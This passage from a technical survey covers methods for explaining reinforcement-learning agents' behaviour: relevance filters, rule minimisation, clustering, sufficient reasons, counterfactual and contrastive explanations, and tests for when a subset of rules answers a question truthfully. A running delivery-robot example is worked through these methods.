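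Their remedy is a relevance filter, which uses knowledge of the task to make three lists before the minimisation:

- the relevant agents, here all three robots
- the relevant predicates, here only the two about the victim
- the sets of actions that count as a rescue, here the drone rescuing together with either ground robot.

A state is then a target only if the whole team action contains one of these sets, and the algorithm receives only the relevant predicates of the relevant agents. A filtered answer can include the helper. In one answer from the survey, robot III rescues a victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim.

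The filter also makes the computation manageable. In the worst case, the algorithm's work grows like the number of possible rule bodies, roughly as 3 to the power of the number of predicates. Three robots with six predicates each have 18 in total, and 3¹⁸ is about 387 million. The filter keeps two predicates per robot, and 3⁶ is only 729. These are the times for one "when" question in several of the tests, on a laptop and with a limit of an hour:

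| Task | Agents | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 4 | over an hour | 0.03 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Warehouse | 19 | over an hour | 3.9 s |
| Food gathering | 4 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
| Food gathering | 9 | over an hour | 0.2 s |

The filtered answers were also shorter in the larger cases that both versions could finish. With four agents, the number of clauses fell from 12 to 5 in the warehouse and from 10 to 2 in the food-gathering task.

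But the filter depends on a person knowing in advance what matters to the agents. An engineer might reasonably decide that a parcel has nothing to do with turning and remove that predicate for the delivery robot. That would bring back the clash in the four-row table above, and no answer could include the one condition that explains the robot's odd behaviour. The engineer also supplies the requirement for cooperation. The method finds the states where the drone and a ground robot rescue a victim together, but it doesn't discover that the drone needs help.

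For "what" questions, the filter narrows the answer but can also make it false. When the drone detects the victim, the unfiltered answer lists everything it may do (rescue, move or wait), while the filtered answer is that it is most likely to rescue the victim. The filtered answer can be false because the printed procedure discards irrelevant actions before it counts. If charging were the only action marked as relevant to the battery, the answer would be that the delivery robot is "most likely" to charge when its battery is low, even if it did so in just two of 20 steps.

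### Accepting an inexact description

Another way to reduce the computation is to accept an approximate answer. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) does this for a related task, in which one agent corrects another's plan with a short piece of advice. In the paper's example, a person is trying to leave a burning building. Two squares of the central hallway are on fire, and no combination of predicates picks out exactly those two, so Quine-McCluskey finds no answer. The advice "the central hallway is on fire" covers more squares than are burning, but it sends the person along a safe route.

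Their program starts with a list of possible descriptions and works out in advance which states each one covers. It then chooses the descriptions that minimise

total cost of the descriptions + L × overlaps with the safe route

on the condition that they cover every state the person has to avoid. The cost of a description can be its length, for example, and L is a large number that discourages the program from warning people away from squares they need to cross. This is an *integer program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which each description is either in or out.

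With nearly 10,000 descriptions to choose from, the program took less than 50 seconds in the easier cases, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of descriptions. Tabrez and colleagues put the time for Quine-McCluskey at 60 to 120 seconds for only ten predicates. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in speed, because Boggess and colleagues' unfiltered search handled 18 predicates in less than a tenth of a second. The time must therefore depend heavily on the recorded states and the software. If the list of descriptions contains every combination of n predicates, it has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, so running time that is linear in the length of the list can still be exponential in the number of predicates.

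The exaggeration is harmless in the fire example because the person only has to get out. Someone who asks the delivery robot when it turns wants to predict its behaviour, so an answer that covers too many states will mislead them. An approximate answer to a "when" question should therefore come with a figure for how often it is right.

### From a question to weighted rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* supplies such figures. It also replaces the fixed templates and Boolean minimisation in Hayes and Shah's system. A person types a question in ordinary language, and a language model turns it into a query to a database of the agent's recorded steps. The query for "When do you turn?" would fetch every step in which the action was "turn", and the query for "What do you do when the battery is low?" would fetch every step with a low battery.

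The language model does nothing else. The researchers also tried three models for writing the summaries, but the models left out some of the information and presented the data with errors. A fixed procedure does this part instead:

1. Convert each measurement to a level, such as low or high, using thresholds from one of the methods described earlier.
2. Group similar steps with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
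3. In each group, sort the combinations of levels by frequency, and keep the most common ones until they make up a set share of the group.
4. Keep the predicates that have the same value in all the remaining combinations, and join them with "and".
5. Join the conditions from the different groups with "or".

The delivery robot turns in 22 of 100 steps: 15 with only an obstacle, five with an obstacle and a parcel, and two with an obstacle, a parcel and a low battery. Suppose the clustering puts all 22 in one group and the share in step 3 is 90 per cent. The first two combinations cover 20 of the 22 steps, so the procedure drops the third. Both remaining combinations include an obstacle and exclude a low battery, but only one includes a parcel, so the answer is "when there is an obstacle and the battery is not low". The robot turns in every step that fits this description, but the answer misses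 the two turns with a low battery.

A share of 100 per cent keeps the rare combination. The battery then varies too, so the answer shrinks to "when there is an obstacle". Keeping more data makes the answer less precise here because one rare combination can remove a condition that holds in all the others. The answer would have been exact if the clustering had put the two rare steps in their own group.

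To test such answers, the study turns them into weighted rules. In each state, it picks the action whose matching rules have the highest total weight. The study compared four ways of calculating the weights. The table applies each one to the delivery robot with a low battery, an obstacle and no parcel, a state where two rules disagree and the robot actually charges. The last column gives the average fidelity in the study's own tests, in per cent.

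| Weight | Turn if O | Charge if B and not C | Choice | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of the action's steps in which the condition holds | 22/22 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 | tie | 60.3 |
| 2. Share of the condition's steps in which the agent takes the action | 22/26 = 0.85 | 12/12 = 1.00 | charge | 68.3 |
| 3. Share of all steps with both | 0.22 | 0.12 | turn | 66.8 |
| 4. Weight 1 × weight 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | turn | 66.8 |

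The paper prints the same fraction for the first two weights, but its text shows that the second is the rule's precision. Weighting by precision gave the highest fidelity, as one would expect, because the other three weights favour common actions or broad conditions over reliable rules. Adding precisions can still select the wrong action. For example, two overlapping rules for going forward, each right 60 per cent of the time, would outvote a rule for charging that is always right.

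### Clustering compared with Boolean minimisation

The study ran both methods on its four tasks, with two levels per measurement. The figures are averages over several settings. Neglecting rare actions lowers the rules' F1 more than their fidelity. Length is the number of conditions.

| Task | Method | Fidelity | F1 | Length | Steps matching no rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | minimisation | no answer | – | – | – |
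| CartPole | clustering | 73.2 | 72.3 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Mountain Car | minimisation | no answer | – | – | – |
| Mountain Car | clustering | 75.1 | 54.0 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| LunarLander | minimisation | 42.8 | 35.1 | 56.9 | 0 |
| LunarLander | clustering | 41.4 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Antenna tilt | minimisation | 72.0 | 60.2 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Antenna tilt | clustering | 72.6 | 52.4 | 17.9 | 3.1 |

Minimisation gave no answer in CartPole and Mountain Car for the same reason that the delivery robot has none when "carrying a parcel" is the only predicate. In both tasks, at least one action was taken under every combination of levels, so the shortest formula for that action was "true". These two tasks also have the fewest combinations. With two levels per measurement, Mountain Car's two measurements give four combinations and CartPole's four measurements give 16, so 10,000 recorded steps can easily cover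 them all.

Where minimisation gave an answer, it scored about the same as clustering on fidelity and higher on F1. Clustering's clearest advantages in these cases were on LunarLander, where its explanation was less than half as long and its rules lost fewer points when they controlled the lander. But its explanation left 17 per cent of the steps uncovered.

The main argument for clustering, that it always produces an answer, is weaker than it looks, because minimisation's failures on CartPole and Mountain Car came from how it chose its target states. If it had instead used the most common action for each combination of levels, as in the compromise for the delivery robot, it would probably have produced rules for both, but the study didn't test this version.

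Clustering scales better than minimisation because the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of predicates, rather than exponentially. An agent with dozens of measurements would therefore need clustering, a relevance filter or some other shortcut.

### Dropping rare conditions

The study also varied the share of each group that the summary keeps. These are averages over the four tasks:

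| Share kept (%) | Steps matching no rule (%) | Contradictions | Fidelity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 64.6 | 53.3 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 64.6 | 53.0 |
| 70 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| 90 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 67.3 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.5 | 63.1 | 42.6 |

Keeping more of the data steadily increased coverage and reduced contradictions. Fidelity was highest at 70 per cent, which the study used from then on. Going from 90 to 100 per cent lowered fidelity by four points and F1 by ten. The length stayed at 15.9 conditions because each group gives one condition, however much of it the summary keeps.

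The study concludes that rare combinations are probably outliers. The delivery robot example suggests another explanation, that a few rare steps remove useful conditions from a group's description, as they did with "the battery is not low". Those steps may still be genuine. The robot always turns when it has a low battery, an obstacle and a parcel. Someone who has just watched it do so may be asking about exactly that case, but an answer tuned for average fidelity would leave it out.

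### Questions about the order of tasks

"When" can also refer to the order of events. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a method that lets a person propose a sequence of tasks for a team and ask why the team doesn't follow it. In one example, the person expects robots I and II to remove an obstacle, then robot I alone to rescue a victim, and finally robots II and III to put out a fire.

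The method first builds a graph of recorded progress, in which each node records which robots have completed which tasks. A *model checker*, which searches all the paths through such a graph, looks for one that contains the tasks in the proposed order. If it finds none, the trained robots run again from the points where they came closest to that order, in case the record was incomplete. If there is still no such path, the method finds the first task that fails. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then compares the states in which the robots completed that task with all the other states.

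In the example, the proposed sequence fails first because the fire task has to come before the obstacle task. The method corrects the order, checks the sequence again, and finds a second reason, which is that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. With both corrections the sequence is possible, so the method stops. In the tests, finding a possible sequence took at most 24.4 seconds. Explaining an impossible one took up to 126.8 seconds, for nine agents and five tasks.

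Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that a "no" is only as reliable as the sampling, and the experiments used just ten extra runs of at most 50 steps. A "yes" may be less certain than they claim, because the graph leaves out the robots' positions, so a path could combine parts of two recorded runs that no single run could follow. The answers are also worded too strongly. "The robots cannot remove the obstacle" sounds like a physical limit, but the record would look the same if the trained robots had merely learned to fight the fire first.

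In that study, one policy controls the whole team. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study teams in which each agent acts on what it can see nearby and there is no shared clock. The record then shows the order of only some tasks. If agents 2 and 4 complete task C together after one of them has completed task A, A came before C. If agent 1 completed task B separately, the record doesn't show whether B came before or after C. The answer to "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" is therefore that A *must* be complete and B *may* need to be.

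For comparison, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each agent separately and merged the answers. In search and rescue, with nine agents and seven tasks, the merged answer had 54 conditions, while the new method gave nine certain and two uncertain ones. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the merged answer had 267 conditions. The new method gave 153, all uncertain, so its answer was a very long list of conditions that might matter.

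The answer to the reverse question, "What do the agents do after task C?", also has a list of certain tasks and a list of possible ones. "Certain" is misleading here, because the printed procedure adds a task to that list if it directly followed C in any recorded episode. If D followed C in one episode and E followed it in another, the answer is that the agents complete both D and E after C, even if they never did both in the same episode.

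*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) answers questions about sequences with video clips instead of rules. In a driving simulation, a person can use menus to request clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The system translates these choices into a logical formula about time and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. The menus allow 30,000 questions for the driving task and over ten billion for the arcade game Frogger. The system doesn't need access to the agent's code, but viewers have to infer any general pattern from the clips themselves. Someone who watched a few clips of the delivery robot turning at obstacles, sometimes with a parcel and sometimes without, could easily conclude that the parcel made no difference.

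## How does a system answer "Why this?" and "Why not that?"

A "when" question is about a pattern across many states, but "Why did you turn?" and "Why didn't you charge?" are about one decision. The simplest answer is the rule that applied at that moment. But that rule may contain conditions that made no difference, and it doesn't mention the action the person expected, called the *foil*.

### From a decision tree to an answer

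PolicyExplainer, an interactive program that Mishra, Soni and colleagues described in *Why?* (2021), answers such questions with a decision tree. The tree learns from every state in the task, labelled with the agent's action there. Because it will never meet a new state, overfitting does no harm, and it can grow until it matches the agent in at least 99 per cent of states. To explain an action, the program does the following:

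1. Follow the current state's path through the tree to a leaf.
2. Note the range of values that each test allows, and merge tests on the same feature. For example, "at least 20" and "below 60" become "from 20 up to 60".
3. Show these ranges as the conditions of a rule.

For a "why not" question, the program finds the nearest state in which the agent takes the foil. It works out the rule for that state in the same way and shows the two rules together.

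Suppose the delivery robot has a low battery, an obstacle ahead and a parcel. It turns, and someone asks why it didn't charge. In the decision tree from the second section, the path for this state gives the rule "turn if there is an obstacle, the battery is low and there is a parcel". The nearest state in which the robot charges differs only in having no parcel, and its rule is "charge if there is an obstacle, the battery is low and there is no parcel". The system therefore answers that the robot didn't charge because it has a parcel.

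Mishra and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to bring two boxes to a goal. It can carry both at once but has learned to carry one at a time. A user notices that the robot moves east with one box when it could have picked up the other, and asks why. The two rules show that the robot moves east when it has room for one more box, and picks up a box when it has room for two.

The path can also include conditions that have nothing to do with the action. For example, the delivery robot's rule for turning includes the low-battery condition only because the tree happened to test the battery before the parcel.

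### Sufficient reasons

A set of facts about the current state is a *sufficient reason* for an action if the agent takes that action in every state that shares those facts. The reason is *minimal* if removing any fact would make it insufficient. One decision may have several minimal reasons of different sizes (*Procedure without Judgment*, 2026).

When all three predicates are true, the delivery robot has only one minimal reason to turn, which is that there is an obstacle and it is carrying a parcel. It would turn with any battery level. But if the battery is charged, there are two minimal reasons:

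- **Obstacle and battery not low:** the robot turns with or without a parcel.
- **Obstacle and carrying:** the robot turns whether or not the battery is low.

PolicyExplainer would show whichever of these explanations its tree contained. If every state counts once, testing the battery and testing the parcel separate the obstacle states equally well, so the explanation would depend on how the software breaks ties.

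Both explanations contain two facts, so length is no basis for choosing between them. The first applies in 20 of 100 steps and the second in only seven, so the first covers more of the robot's behaviour. But the second is easier to check, because a bystander can see the parcel but may not be able to see the battery level.

Both reasons can mislead someone who wants to know which change would have led to a different action. If the robot turned "because there was an obstacle and the battery was not low", a person might wrongly conclude that it would have charged if the battery had been low. It would still have turned, because of the parcel. Removing the obstacle is the only single change that would have led to a different action. A better answer is "there was an obstacle, and either the charged battery or the parcel was enough to rule out charging". If there is room for only one reason, the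 broader one is a sensible default, unless the person can't observe the facts in it.

### Computing reasons for neural networks

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) computes sufficient reasons directly from an agent's network, without a surrogate. It uses a *verifier*, a program that can prove that no input of a certain kind leads to a certain output. The basic method starts with all the facts about a state and tries to remove them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the action still can't change, the fact stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in.

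When the delivery robot has an obstacle ahead, a parcel and a charged battery, the method gives the reason "obstacle and battery not low" if it tries to remove the parcel fact first, and "obstacle and carrying" if it tries to remove the battery fact first. It needs only one check per fact, but each check can be slow for a large network. The reason it finds is guaranteed to be minimal, meaning that no fact can be removed from it, but a different reason with fewer facts may exist.

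Bassan and colleagues find the smallest sufficient reasons by using a link between "why" and "why not". They first look for the smallest sets of facts whose change could alter the action. The robot has two such sets. Removing the obstacle makes it go forward, and changing both the battery and the parcel makes it charge. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one fact from each set, because otherwise all the facts in a set could still change and alter the action. The smallest combinations that do this are the obstacle with the battery and the obstacle with the parcel, which are the two reasons above.

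These methods were tested on agents that cross a grid and observe eight facts at each step. An explanation had to include enough of these facts to determine every action in a run of up to 14 steps. Explaining each step separately took about a second and gave 34 facts on average. Accounting for how one step limits the next cut this to 18 facts in about the same time. Searching for the smallest explanation took 39 seconds and gave 7 facts on average, and it finished in 99.7 per cent of cases.

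One eight-step run needed only five of 64 facts. Most of these described where the agent started, which together with its moves determines its later positions. A reader who doesn't know how the grid works would not see why five facts are enough.

Sufficient reasons can also include more facts than necessary, because they may allow for states that never occur. If the delivery robot's battery were low only when it had a parcel, an obstacle alone would always make it turn. But a verifier that checked every combination would still require a second fact.

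### The smallest change that alters the action

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the smallest change to a state that would make the agent act differently. It needs no access to the network's weights. It checks the agent's action in every state one change away, then continues outwards from the states where the action stays the same. A change to a number is measured by the difference between the values, while any change to a category, such as colour, counts as 1. The rule for categories avoids a weakness in PolicyExplainer's distance, which treats features as coordinates. If four places are numbered 0 to 3, place 3 counts as further from place 0 than place 1 is, even if the numbers are only labels.

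When all three of the delivery robot's predicates are true, there are three single changes to try:

| Change | New action |
|---|---|
| battery no longer low | turn |
| no obstacle | forward |
| no parcel | charge |

The answer to "Why not charge?" is therefore "because of the parcel; without it, the robot would have charged". The answer to "Why not go forward?" is "because of the obstacle". Elashkin and Grumberg's program finds the nearest change that leads to *any* other action, so a system that answers about a particular foil has to keep only the changes that lead to that foil, and search further if there are none.

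The program also reports the connected group of states around the current one in which the agent takes the same action. When a trained agent in a taxi game decided to pick up a passenger, this group contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one place made the agent drive instead, as one would hope. For one decision to drive south, the group contained 125 states.

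These results are exact, but the search takes longer as the group grows. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), work on such *counterfactual* explanations for reinforcement learning has so far been limited to simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Even a small change may not be useful, and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, stresses that the change should be feasible. Someone who wants the delivery robot to charge can take the parcel off it, but can't act on an answer that requires a different building.

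### Why this rather than that?

People usually ask "why" because something surprised them, so the answer should address what they expected. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to show how an answer can miss the question. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

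Knowing the foil also makes the answer shorter. The delivery robot in the earlier example faces an obstacle, carries a parcel and has a charged battery. "Why did you turn rather than go forward?" needs only "because there was an obstacle", since the robot never goes forward at one. "Why did you turn rather than charge?" needs only "because the battery was not low" or "because I was carrying a parcel". Each answer contains one fact, instead of the two in a sufficient reason, because it has to rule out only one alternative rather than all of them.

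Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the foil to filter a full explanation. His agents are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, rather than trained networks. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card before getting coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If the question is why the agent took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

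A good answer can also include the change that would have produced the foil. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) pairs every reason with such a change. In its example, a robot ends a task because the user's frustration is 0.8, and would have repeated the sequence if the frustration had been 0.7 or less.

### Guessing the foil

People often leave the foil unstated. Winikoff therefore keeps every part of the explanation that matters for at least one possible foil. When all three predicates are true for the delivery robot, the obstacle rules out going forward and the parcel rules out charging. Together, the obstacle and the parcel are exactly the sufficient reason for turning. This answer is safe but no shorter than one that ignores the foil.

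A system can instead guess. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, do this for smart homes, where people write the rules themselves. When one rule has fired and the user may have expected another, their program scores the other rules on four things:

- how similar their conditions are to those of the rule that fired
- whether the user wrote them
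- how often they fire
- how often the system has explained them before.

The similarity between two rules is the number of conditions they share divided by the number of distinct conditions across both. Suppose one rule turns on the air conditioning when it is hot, it is summer and someone is in the room, and another turns on a fan when it is hot and someone is in the room. The rules share two of three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

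This works badly for the delivery robot. Suppose it turns when it has a low battery, an obstacle and a parcel. The rule that fired, "turn if O and C", has a similarity of 1/3 to "forward if not O and C" and 0 to "charge if B and not C", which also fires least often. The program would therefore guess that the person expected the robot to go forward, although someone who has just seen the battery warning probably expected it to charge. Even a correct guess would hardly help, because the program's answer in such cases always names the foil and gives the conditions of the rule that fired, without explaining why the foil's own rule didn't apply.

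Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people make this guess. They gave about 200 people 15 short stories, each with several possible foils. One group chose the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Other groups chose what they expected to happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. A system should therefore consider what else was plausible given everything now known, including the battery warning.

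Language models could make such guesses, but the older models in the study were unreliable. GPT-5.2 chose the most common human answer for 10 of the 15 stories, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 12. Newer models may do better, but asking the person which action they expected is easier.

### A formal contrast between outcomes

The answers so far compare conditions. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, compare what each action leads to. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The *impact* of taking action a in state s is

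impact(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × value(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value can be any quantity of interest, such as the expected distance to the destination.

In their example, a robot in square 10 of a grid can go east or south. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The expected distance to the destination is 5.555 from the square to the east, 9.999 from the square to the south and 6.666 from square 10 itself. This gives

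- east: 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 5.67
- south: 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 9.67

Chen and colleagues call a state *critical* if the difference between its highest and lowest impact is above a threshold, and their system explains only the actions in critical states. The *responsibility* of an action is its impact minus the lowest impact available in that state. It is 0 for east and 4 for south. Lower is better because the impact is a distance. *Constrictiveness* depends on how many choices remain at later critical states, which is four after going east and two after going south. The resulting explanation is that the robot goes east because this leads to the shortest and most flexible route.

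"Shortest" is a good answer to "Why not south?". But when there are more than two actions, responsibility compares an action with an extreme instead of the foil, which is the action the person asked about. The delivery robot in an earlier example, which had a low battery and an obstacle, had Q-values of 7.0 for charging, 6.2 for turning and −3.0 for going forward. The responsibility of charging would be 10, its difference from going forward. Someone who asks why the robot didn't turn needs the difference from turning, which is only 0.8. Subtracting the foil's value directly would fix this.

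"Most flexible" is more doubtful. The reward in the example counts only distance, so the extra choices are a side effect of the route and not a reason for taking it.

### Conditions without a purpose

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, object that Hayes and Shah's method shows what an agent does but not why. The objection applies to rules in general. "The robot didn't charge because it was carrying a parcel" is true, and it helps a person predict what the robot will do next time. But there could be different explanations behind it. Perhaps late deliveries cost reward. Or perhaps the robot rarely had both a parcel and a low battery during training, and never learned to charge in that situation. The rule would be the same in both cases, but an engineer would change the reward in the first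 and the training in the second.

The objection is right about rules alone, but one can add predicted outcomes to them. Van der Waa and colleagues do this by simulating two policies, the agent's own and one that follows the person's suggestion:

1. Add a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions, so that the agent prefers them. The bonus is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. Further away, the agent returns to its usual behaviour.
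2. Run both policies in a model of the environment, which a program can learn if nobody has written one.
3. Translate the results into outcomes that a person would recognise, such as falling into a trap.
4. Report the outcomes that differ.

Suppose the delivery robot's own policy delivers the parcel on time and then reaches the charger with 3 per cent of its battery left. If it charges first, the parcel arrives late. Both policies deliver the parcel and charge the battery, so the comparison leaves those outcomes out. The system combines the remaining difference with the rule and answers, "the robot didn't charge because it was carrying a parcel, and charging first would have made the parcel late". If the simulation instead showed the robot running out of battery on the way, the rule would describe a mistake, and the system should not invent a purpose for it.

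*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains an action in one sentence that combines conditions, goals and later actions. The conditions come from a small decision tree that imitates the agent, and the goals come from a graph of how actions affect the environment and the reward. A neural network predicts which later action the current one makes possible. In StarCraft II, the answer to "Why not build barracks?" is roughly that the agent has fewer than 18 units, so it trains a marine, which lets it attack and destroy more enemy units and buildings.

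Some parts of such an answer are more reliable than others. The tree predicted the agent's actions 97 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 68 per cent of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, so the conditions can be wrong. The goal comes from the graph rather than the agent, so the answer would name the same goal even if the agent had learned to train marines for some other reason. The paper criticises earlier causal explanations for showing why an action would be a good idea instead of why the agent chose it, but the goals in its own explanations are open to the same criticism.

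Some agents choose an action because of its predicted outcome. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains the decisions of a program that schedules hospital nurses by minimising penalties. For example, assigning one nurse to a shift that needs three adds a 7-point penalty. To explain a decision, the framework works out which penalties the alternative would have caused. This explanation matches how the scheduler decided, because it chose its plan to avoid those penalties.

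A trained network may choose its action without predicting any outcome. Its training favoured actions that led to reward, so the penalty for late deliveries may be why the behaviour developed, but the simulation doesn't prove this. Removing the penalty and training the robot again would be a more direct test. If the robot still ignored a low battery whenever it had a parcel, the penalty could not be the whole explanation.

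## When is a subset of the rules a true answer?

Someone who asks about an agent usually sees only a few of the rules, and these can mislead in two ways. A rule may be correct in its place in a list but false when quoted alone. Or every rule shown may be true, but the omitted rules would have changed the person's mind.

### Filtering, ranking and learning anew

A system can *filter* a fixed rule set, keeping every rule that could apply to the question. It can also *rank* the rules by some score and keep the best few, or *learn* new rules from the recorded steps the question is about, as Hayes and Shah's system does.

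Filtering takes little computation because the program only reads through the rules. Its answers are consistent because they all come from the same fixed set of rules and leave out nothing relevant. However, they can be long, and they are only as accurate as that set. Ranking takes hardly more computation and gives shorter answers, but what a person sees depends on the score and the cut-off. Although learning needs a new search for each question, it can find conditions that suit the question even where the fixed rules describe the agent badly.

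Answers learned separately can contradict each other. Suppose a learner answers two questions about the delivery robot by minimizing the cost function from the second section, with a penalty of 3 per rule and condition. It answers "When do you turn?" with "if there is an obstacle" and "When do you charge?" with "if the battery is low and there is no parcel". These answers prescribe both turning and charging in the 4 of 100 steps with a low battery, an obstacle and no parcel. A fixed set of rules can contain the same conflict, but its developers can find and remove it before anyone asks a question.

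### Rules cut from an ordered list

As the first section showed, the second line of the robot's list, "if there is an obstacle, turn", is wrong in 4 of 26 obstacle steps when quoted alone. The size of such errors depends on the list as well as the agent. The five-line list that sequential covering produced is also exact, but its second line, "if the battery is not low, turn", is wrong in 60 of 80 steps when quoted alone, and its third, "if there is no parcel, charge", is wrong in 55 of 67.

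Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, avoid ordered lists for this reason, since a reader has to think through all the earlier rules to understand a later one. The alternative is to write the order into each rule. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, express this as a formula. A rule decides the action exactly when

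(all its own conditions hold) and (for each earlier rule, at least one condition fails)

The robot's second line becomes "turn if there is an obstacle, and either the battery is not low or there is a parcel", which has three conditions instead of one. Splitting the "either … or" gives two rules, "turn if O and not B" and "turn if O and C", with four conditions in total. Repairing the third line in the same way gives the unordered set of five rules and ten conditions from the first section.

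The number of extra conditions grows quickly in longer lists. If every rule has three conditions, the tenth rule needs 27 extra conditions. Splitting it into separate rules could give up to 3⁹, or 19,683, rules, although many of these would merge or be impossible. A program can safely ignore earlier rules that prescribe the same action as the tenth, or that can never apply at the same time as it. In a spoken answer, an "unless" clause is usually shortest.

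Even the rule that decided a particular case can explain it badly. In one of Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's examples, the deciding rule has four conditions, but two of them are enough to guarantee the outcome. In the robot's list, the deciding rule can have too few conditions. When all three predicates are true, line 2 decides, and its only condition is the obstacle. But an obstacle alone doesn't guarantee a turn, so the sufficient reason also includes the parcel.

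### Checking a rule against the full list

A program can check a rule before quoting it by searching for a state that meets the rule's conditions but where the full list gives a different action. For "if O, turn", the search finds the state with a low battery, an obstacle and no parcel, which is the exception the answer should mention.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no algorithm can do this check quickly for every list unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even finding out whether a list ever produces a particular action can be hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a list in which each rule rejects one forbidden combination, so the default action occurs only if the puzzle has a solution. Both questions are easy for decision trees, because a program can follow each path to its end. For unordered rule sets, finding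 out whether an action ever occurs is easy, but finding a minimal sufficient reason is still hard.

These are worst cases, and the lists people use in practice seem manageable. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists on 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list. They found every minimal reason for every case in the data within half an hour per list, using a SAT solver (a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula). A system that quotes single rules from such a list therefore has time to check them first. The experiments treated all measurements as categories, so they don't show how long the check would take for rules with weighted sums.

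### Conflicts in unordered sets

Rules in an unordered set should need no such repair. But if two overlapping rules prescribe different actions, the system has to choose between them, which can effectively make the set ordered again. Lakkaraju and Caruana choose the rule that agrees more often with the original model.

If the robot's rules include "turn if O" and "charge if B and not C", the second, which is always right, takes precedence wherever both apply. The set then behaves like an ordered list, and "turn if O" has the same four exceptions as before. Quoting single rules is safe only if overlapping rules always give the same action, as the robot's original five do.

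### Four tests for an answer

A set of rules offered as an answer should pass four tests:

- Each rule is true when quoted alone.
- Each rule bears on the question, meaning that it can apply in a state the question concerns.
- Together, the rules imply the answer.
- No rule can be dropped without losing part of the answer.

Here are five possible answers to "When do you turn?":

| Rules shown | Result |
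|---|---|
| turn if O | false alone in 4 of 26 steps |
| turn if O and not B | incomplete, misses 2 of 22 turns |
| turn if O and not B; turn if O and C; charge if B and not C | the third rule has no bearing on turning |
| turn if O and not B; turn if O and C; turn if B, O and C | the third rule adds nothing to the second |
| turn if O and not B; turn if O and C | passes all four tests |

An irrelevant rule also fails the fourth test, but a program can check each rule's relevance separately, while redundancy depends on the other rules shown. The third test's requirements depend on the question. An answer to "When do you turn?" has to cover every turn. An answer to why the robot turned just now needs only one sufficient reason, so "turn if O and C" could pass by itself.

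A program can run these tests on a surrogate's rules without querying the agent, but passing them then shows only that the answer follows from the rules. The answer can still be false if the rules imitate the agent imperfectly, so it also needs a comparison with the agent's recorded actions, such as Veronese and colleagues' activation rate.

### Weighing agreement against length

Sometimes an exact answer is too long to be useful. A system can then make the same trade-off as Boolean rule learning, but only over the question's steps, and look for the subset of rules S with the highest

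score(S) = agreement − λ × (number of rules + number of conditions)

where the agreement is the share of the question's steps in which S gives the agent's action, and λ is the price of each extra rule or condition.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and a system can show line 1 of the robot's list, line 2, or both in order. The table gives each option's score for two questions: what the robot does at an obstacle, and what it does at an obstacle when its battery is low.

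| Lines shown | At an obstacle (26 steps) | At an obstacle with a low battery (6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/26 − 0.3 = −0.15 | 4/6 − 0.3 = 0.37 |
| 2 | 22/26 − 0.2 = 0.65 | 2/6 − 0.2 = 0.13 |
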